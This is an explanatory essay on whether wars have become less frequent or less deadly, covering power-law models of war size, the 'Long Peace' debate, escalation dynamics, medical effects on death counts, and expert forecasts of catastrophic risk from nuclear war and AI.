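The death rate from war depends on both how often states start conflicts and how far those conflicts escalate. Braumoeller (2019), in *Only the dead*, examined the two separately. He measured how often states start conflicts by comparing the number of conflicts with the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight each other. A world of 50 states has 1,225 possible pairs and a world of 195 has 18,915, but most of those pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have no means or reason to fight. Counting only the relevant pairs, Braumoeller found that states started conflicts increasingly often for nearly two centuries, and that the rate dropped only after the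 Cold War ended.

He attributes these changes to international orders, such as the Concert of Europe after Napoleon or the Western alliance after 1945, whose members learned to settle disputes without fighting. In his view, how often wars start depends on politics rather than weaponry.

He found no good evidence that wars had become less deadly, in either total deaths or deaths per head. Spagat (2023), in *The Decline of Conventional War*, quotes the conclusion that if escalation still works as it used to, it is "not at all unlikely" that a war worse than either world war will happen within the reader's lifetime. That conclusion depends on how often very large wars occur, and there have been few to study.

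### Why averages mislead

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that large wars are rarer than small ones, but much more common than they would be if wars varied in size the way people vary in height. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this pattern with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

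For wars above about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fit a power law:

Relative frequency of wars of size x ∝ x^−1.53

To get the chance that a war is at least a certain size, one adds up all the larger sizes too, which lowers the exponent by 1:

Chance that a war reaches size x = (x ÷ 7,061)^−0.53

A war ten times larger is therefore about 0.3 times (10^−0.53) as likely. Because it also kills ten times as many people, each tenfold step up in size accounts for about three times as many deaths as the step below it. The table shows the formula applied to 100 wars.

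| Battle deaths in the war | Wars out of 100 | Deaths in all those wars together |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 to 70,000 | 70 | 1.6 million |
| 70,000 to 700,000 | 21 | 4.6 million |
| 700,000 to 7 million | 6 | 14 million |
| 7 million to 70 million | 2 | 40 million |
| More than 70 million | 1 (0.8 before rounding) | No limit in the formula |

The two wars in the fourth row kill about twice as many people as the 97 smaller ones combined. If a list of wars includes none that large, its average is far too low, and adding one can multiply it. In the real data, the median war killed 7,900 soldiers and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. With an exponent below 2, the formula has no finite average, because as wars get larger, the deaths per war rise faster than the number of wars falls.

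The average death toll of a war must be finite in reality, since no war can kill more people than are alive. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb built this limit into their estimate. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians, and adjusted the tolls for population growth. Conflicts with adjusted tolls above 145,000 averaged 17.7 million deaths. Allowing for possible wars worse than any on record raised the estimated average to 36.9 million. When they changed or removed some of the data at random, the tail of the distribution stayed almost as heavy.

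They argue that technology has raised the maximum number of people a war could kill. A war in ancient Italy could not kill anyone in Australia, they write, whereas modern weapons and connections between countries could in principle let a war kill everyone. This is a reasonable inference about what is now possible, but it does not come from their statistics.

### How long the peace would have to last

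In 1986, the historian John Gaddis called the decades since 1945 the "Long Peace" because the superpowers had avoided war with each other despite many provocations. A long gap between huge wars does not prove that they have become less likely. Cirillo and Taleb found an average of 93 years between the starts of conflicts that killed at least 5 million people. If such wars come at random at that rate, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52 per cent. Their count also depends on whether indirect deaths are included. If they are, and the International Rescue Committee's estimate of 5.4 million excess deaths in Congo is right, the gap ended around 2000.

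In a more detailed test, Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began about every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939 and about every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated histories that kept the real dates of the 95 wars but gave each war a size picked at random from the real list, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. About 62 per cent of these histories had a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the years since 1940, so luck could easily produce a Long Peace. About 11 per cent had a stretch as violent as 1914–39.

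To find out how long the peace would have to last to count as a real change, he assumed that large wars would continue at the postwar pace of one every 12.8 years. It would take about another 100 years, counting from 2003, before fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated histories looked as peaceful. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

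Russia's invasion of Ukraine started the only war between states since 2003 that has clearly passed 26,625 battle deaths. At the average rate for 1823–2003, about three wars of that size would have started between 2004 and 2026, and the chance of one or none was roughly 19 per cent. The recent record therefore slightly favours the view that large wars have become less frequent, but it is still quite consistent with an unchanged rate.

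### Newer data and re-estimates

Clauset did not find a change, but his data may hide one. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, argues that the Correlates of War list he used makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For that century, the list includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, although European armies were conquering much of both, and it leaves out the Opium Wars in China.

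The three researchers used a newer dataset, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, whether or not the fighters had a recognised state. Before 1951, about 1.34 wars started each year. At that rate, 82 would have started between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few wars would be below one in 10,000.

There were 28 wars above the median size of about 4,200 soldiers killed, compared with an expected 40. A shortfall that large would have only about a 3 per cent chance of happening by luck. The data gave no good evidence of a decline in the largest quarter of wars, but wars of that size are so rare that 61 years of data would probably not reveal even a substantial decline.

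They did not find that wars had become smaller, and the typical war after 1950 killed somewhat more soldiers than the typical earlier one. Three wars before 1900 killed over 100,000 soldiers each (0.3 per decade), as did seven between 1900 and 1950 (1.4 per decade) and four after 1950 (0.7 per decade). States have fought less often since Korea, but very large wars have been more frequent than in the nineteenth century, when weapons were far less powerful. With only three and four wars to compare, chance could easily explain the difference, and so could larger populations and conscription.

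Two papers from 2026 estimate when the pattern changed. *Pi-Change* (2026) divides combat deaths into periods and finds support for a decline in the lethality of large conflicts over the past 80 years. But its method assumes in advance that 1914 and 1939 are likely turning points, so it is not a fully independent test. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) finds a change in the battle deaths of the 95 wars up to 2003 and refines the estimated date using the frequency of certain words in books, an idea Pinker suggested. This works only if writing about war changed at the same time as the deadliness of war, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

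*After the Hemoclysm* noted by March 2023 that the war in Ukraine was almost certainly among the largest quarter of conventional wars since 1800. It took the view that one such war could not reverse its results, but also said that the decline might already have ended.

### How wars become large

Large wars mostly become large through escalation, rather than by starting large or lasting unusually long. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared battle deaths from one year to the next in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. With each further year of fighting, there was about a 10 per cent chance that yearly deaths would roughly double and a 1 per cent chance that they would grow tenfold or more. They were about as likely to fall by roughly half, or to a tenth or less.

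Once a civil war kills more than about 500 people a year in battle, deaths tend to fall, perhaps because rebels run out of recruits and money. Wars between states showed no such tendency. Simulations without escalation produced too few large wars. When deaths in interstate wars could rise or fall twice as fast as in civil wars, the simulated war sizes closely matched those of the past 200 years.

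The evidence on interstate wars is thin. The annual data include only 18 that lasted more than a year, so the researchers used escalation factors from civil wars. Many of the annual figures are also rough because the dataset's compilers had only a multi-year total and divided it evenly among the years. Still, the result suggests that technology might matter most by making extreme escalation more likely. A weapon that kills 20 per cent more people in every war adds 20 per cent to the total. If cheap drone factories or faster targeting instead raised the yearly chance of tenfold growth from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one such jump over four more years of fighting would rise from about 4 to 8 per cent. Those jumps produce the wars that account for most deaths.

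Clauset and his co-authors suggest that foreign support for rebels may let civil wars grow more like wars between states. Sudan is a worrying case because foreign states supply drones and money to both sides. For a hypothetical civil war in a large country such as China or the United States, most of their simulations produced between 1,000 and a million battle deaths. That range is too wide for any plausible adjustment for new weapons to be visible.

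### Why the records cannot isolate technology

To measure a weapon's effect, a researcher would want to compare similar wars fought with and without it, but there are almost no such wars to compare. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, the same year that governments founded the United Nations and the Allies occupied two defeated great powers. American alliances in Europe and Asia, decolonisation and fast economic growth followed within a few years. If the risk of war fell around 1950, any of these could have caused the fall. *After the Hemoclysm* emphasises another possible cause, the lesson of Korea that a war to overturn the status quo ends badly.

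Clauset calls it a profound mystery that the number and size of wars look so stable when population, trade, communication and weapons have changed so much. Two explanations would produce the same statistics. Changes in weapons may have had little effect on deaths per war, or they may have had a large effect that other changes cancelled out, such as soldiers spreading out under heavier fire.

Medicine is the best documented of these offsetting changes. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's finding that armies once had about three wounded soldiers for every one killed, while a modern army such as America's has about ten. If weapons hit 4,000 soldiers in a war, 1,000 die at the older ratio and about 360 at the newer one. The Correlates of War list requires 1,000 deaths, so it would leave out the newer war even though just as many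 soldiers were hit.

Fazal concludes that the fall in war deaths exaggerates how peaceful the world has become. Spagat and colleagues respond that saving more of the wounded is a real part of that decline. Both are right, because they address different questions. Better medicine should be corrected for when judging whether states have become more peaceful, but it belongs in any estimate of whether technology makes wars kill more people, because field surgery and antibiotics are technologies too. These medical gains could shrink, since drones in Ukraine attack the vehicles that evacuate the wounded.

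The textbook chapter compares four measures of deaths in wars from 1816 to 2014. Total deaths per war stay flat, but deaths fall relative to world population, the populations of the warring countries and the size of their armies. The fall relative to army size makes population growth a weaker explanation for the decline, because armies have grown more slowly than populations. The chapter ranks medicine first among the causes, changes in how armies fight second and humanitarian norms last, but presents this ranking as an opinion that the data cannot settle.

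These datasets also miss much of the harm that drones, population records and attacks on infrastructure might cause. Most of them count only soldiers killed in battle, so they leave out massacres of civilians, famine and disease. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China probably killed tens of millions of people, but Project Mars records about 100,000 soldiers killed in action. The main datasets end between 2003 and 2014, before armies used cheap drones in large numbers or AI to choose targets.

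The Project Mars researchers calculated that if wars above the median size started 30 per cent less often, there would be less than an even chance of detecting the change in 61 years of records. A 30 per cent rise caused by autonomous weapons would be about as hard to detect, so statisticians might not notice it until late this century.

### Official and expert assessments of the future

Historical data cannot settle the question, so governments and researchers have asked experts. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which the research organisation RAND carried out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six threats: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. The official definition of such risks, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*,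 includes events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

The overall risk has been rising in recent years and will probably keep rising over the next decade, according to RAND's summary. The risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes is not growing, so the increase comes from the other four threats. RAND treats AI both as a threat and as something that can make the others worse. That is sensible, but it makes the risks hard to add up, because a nuclear war that began with an AI false alarm would belong under two headings. The six threats do not include conventional war between great powers, genocide or state collapse. A judgement that risk is rising is also hard to prove wrong, because ten years without a catastrophe would be consistent with either a rising or a falling risk.

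Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* starts from a historical rate of about two major wars a century, which implies about an 18 per cent chance per decade. That rate does not account for nuclear weapons or AI. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* argues that AI could increase the danger of great-power war. In an Atlantic Council survey published in early 2025, about 40 per cent of some 350 strategists and forecasters expected a world war within ten years. This figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not an estimate of its probability.

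In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise with specialists on each threat and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events a year or two ahead. They exchanged arguments for months and then estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The specialists' median was 8 per cent and the superforecasters' was 4 per cent. For AI, the specialists' median was 12 per cent and the superforecasters' was about 2 per cent. The discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. Specialists may know more, but people who fear a threat are also more likely to specialise in it.

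Statistical formulas avoid these biases, but they fail in other ways when extrapolated too far. Applied to wars of any size, Clauset's exponent of 1.53 implies a 1.7 per cent chance per century of a war with more battle deaths than there are people alive. That would be about 500 times as many as in the largest war in his data. Raising or lowering the exponent by 0.07, its margin of error, changes that chance to 0.6 or 4.6 per cent. The formula is based only on past wars and does not account for how a nuclear war would unfold or end.

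Forecasts about AI have also been unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the wording of a question can change experts' answers substantially. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will match humans at all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047.

Any estimate of how AI will affect war depends on how fast AI improves, and experts disagree widely about that. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less.
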